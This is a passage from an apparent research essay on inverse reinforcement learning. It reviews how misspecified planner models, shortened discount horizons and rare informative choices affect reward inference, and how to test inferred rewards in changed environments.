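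Shah and colleagues conclude that a network loses much more by planning only approximately than it gains by learning a bias. This is true for the perfect planner, where exact planning earned 98.1% and learning from known rewards earned 86.9%. It isn't true on average, because exact planning earned only 8.7% for people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased. A fairer test would include an exact planner that modeled this noise properly. As in Chan and colleagues' study, all the people were simulated.

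### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

A deliberately wrong planner can sometimes improve the result. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with few demonstrations, a discount factor below the true one can lead to a policy closer to the expert's. They bound the loss from using a learned reward and an assumed discount factor γ̂ when the true one is γ₀:

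loss ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) √(ln(|S||Π| / δ) / (2N)) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of observed actions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂ because assuming more foresight allows more explanations of the same few actions. The second is the loss from planning with too little foresight, which disappears as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

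The bound is too loose to identify the best γ̂. If R_max = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, yet the bound's second term alone is 90 at γ̂ = 0.9. The argument also depends on restricting the candidate reward functions. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at γ̂ = 0, which is correct only if the same action has the highest immediate reward in each state under every candidate. If each action could have any reward, a planner with no foresight could reproduce every policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner does.

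The experiments are therefore better evidence. Xu and colleagues simulated perfect planners with a discount factor of 0.99 in four grid tasks, with ten environments each. They tried 20 lower discount factors, fitted a reward under each to 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the discount factor that best predicted the rest. For both IRL methods they tested, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, however much data they used.

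The score for each result was the number of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The results therefore show better imitation, but they don't show that the learned reward was closer to the true one. The simulated experts had long horizons, yet short horizons did better on held-out prediction. This complicates the evidence for short foresight in people, because a short horizon may predict their behavior well partly by reducing overfitting.

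If the discount factor is unknown, more rewards fit the same behavior, as with the discounters who made the same choices but valued the later reward differently. Xu and colleagues therefore count a reward as possible if it makes the expert's policy optimal for at least one discount factor.

### Good predictions and wrong values

A wrong reward can also predict well when the informative choices are rare. *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

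A model that correctly infers the person's goal could easily score worse than one that doesn't. If the first model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, its average NLL over the 100 days is 0.056. If the second model, which infers the goal, predicts every day correctly but with a probability of only 0.94, its NLL is 0.062. The first model would score better, but it would fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would still predict boring work.

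Steinhardt and Evans also simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. Doing the work has a reward of −1, and an observer must infer how much the person values finishing. An observer who assumes consistent planning with random noise is very confident after six days that the reward for finishing is too small to justify the work. When the person finally does the task, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the initial estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care about finishing.

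The essay's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment became available. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, including ones that have never occurred. But Bob may not value smoking, since addiction or a belief that he would relapse anyway could explain the same behavior. Predicting his behavior better, even in new situations, can't show which explanation is right.

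### Testing a reward in a changed environment

For most other cases, the natural test is to infer a reward in one environment, hold it fixed, and predict what the same person does after the rules change. A shortcut to the goal would separate the person who enjoys boring work from the one who endures it. The change has to affect what actions lead to, or when. Changing only the starting point isn't enough, because Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that if two rewards rank all policies in the same order from one start, they also do from any other. The paper also shows that even a correct planner model can't guarantee a reward that works under arbitrary new dynamics, so an analyst may need to fit the reward in several environments first.

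*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for people who are only slightly mistaken. If their behavior in every environment matches that of a noisy planner with a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as their own behavior does, apart from the usual error from limited data. A wrong β is this kind of mistake because it only rescales the reward, but a short horizon often isn't. The bonus that explains why someone enters the nearer room depends on the layout of the maze, so no single reward explains that person's behavior in every maze.

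A prediction can fail even when the inferred reward is right. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between errors in the reward, which come from the original demonstrations, and errors in estimating how the new environment works. People may also need time to adjust to the new environment, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from biased people assume those people's policies stay fixed.

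Some human studies include parts of this test. The gambling experiments by Peterson and colleagues come close, because models learned how people value money from some problems and then predicted choices in others with new payoffs and odds. But most of those predictions were about groups of people. In the traffic games, the rewards inferred under two planners correlated at .75 and .86. The held-out episodes kept the same rules, so they couldn't show which reward would still predict behavior under different ones.

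People in the Wikipedia study and in Ghosal and colleagues' user study had been assigned goals by the task, so the inferences could be checked against those goals. But such a check can't show whether a method would find what people want when nobody has assigned them a goal.

For a person like Bob, Steinhardt and Evans suggest looking instead at choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial of each option, which may better reflect the person's values. A study could infer a reward from someone's everyday behavior and test whether it predicts what that person chooses after such reflection.
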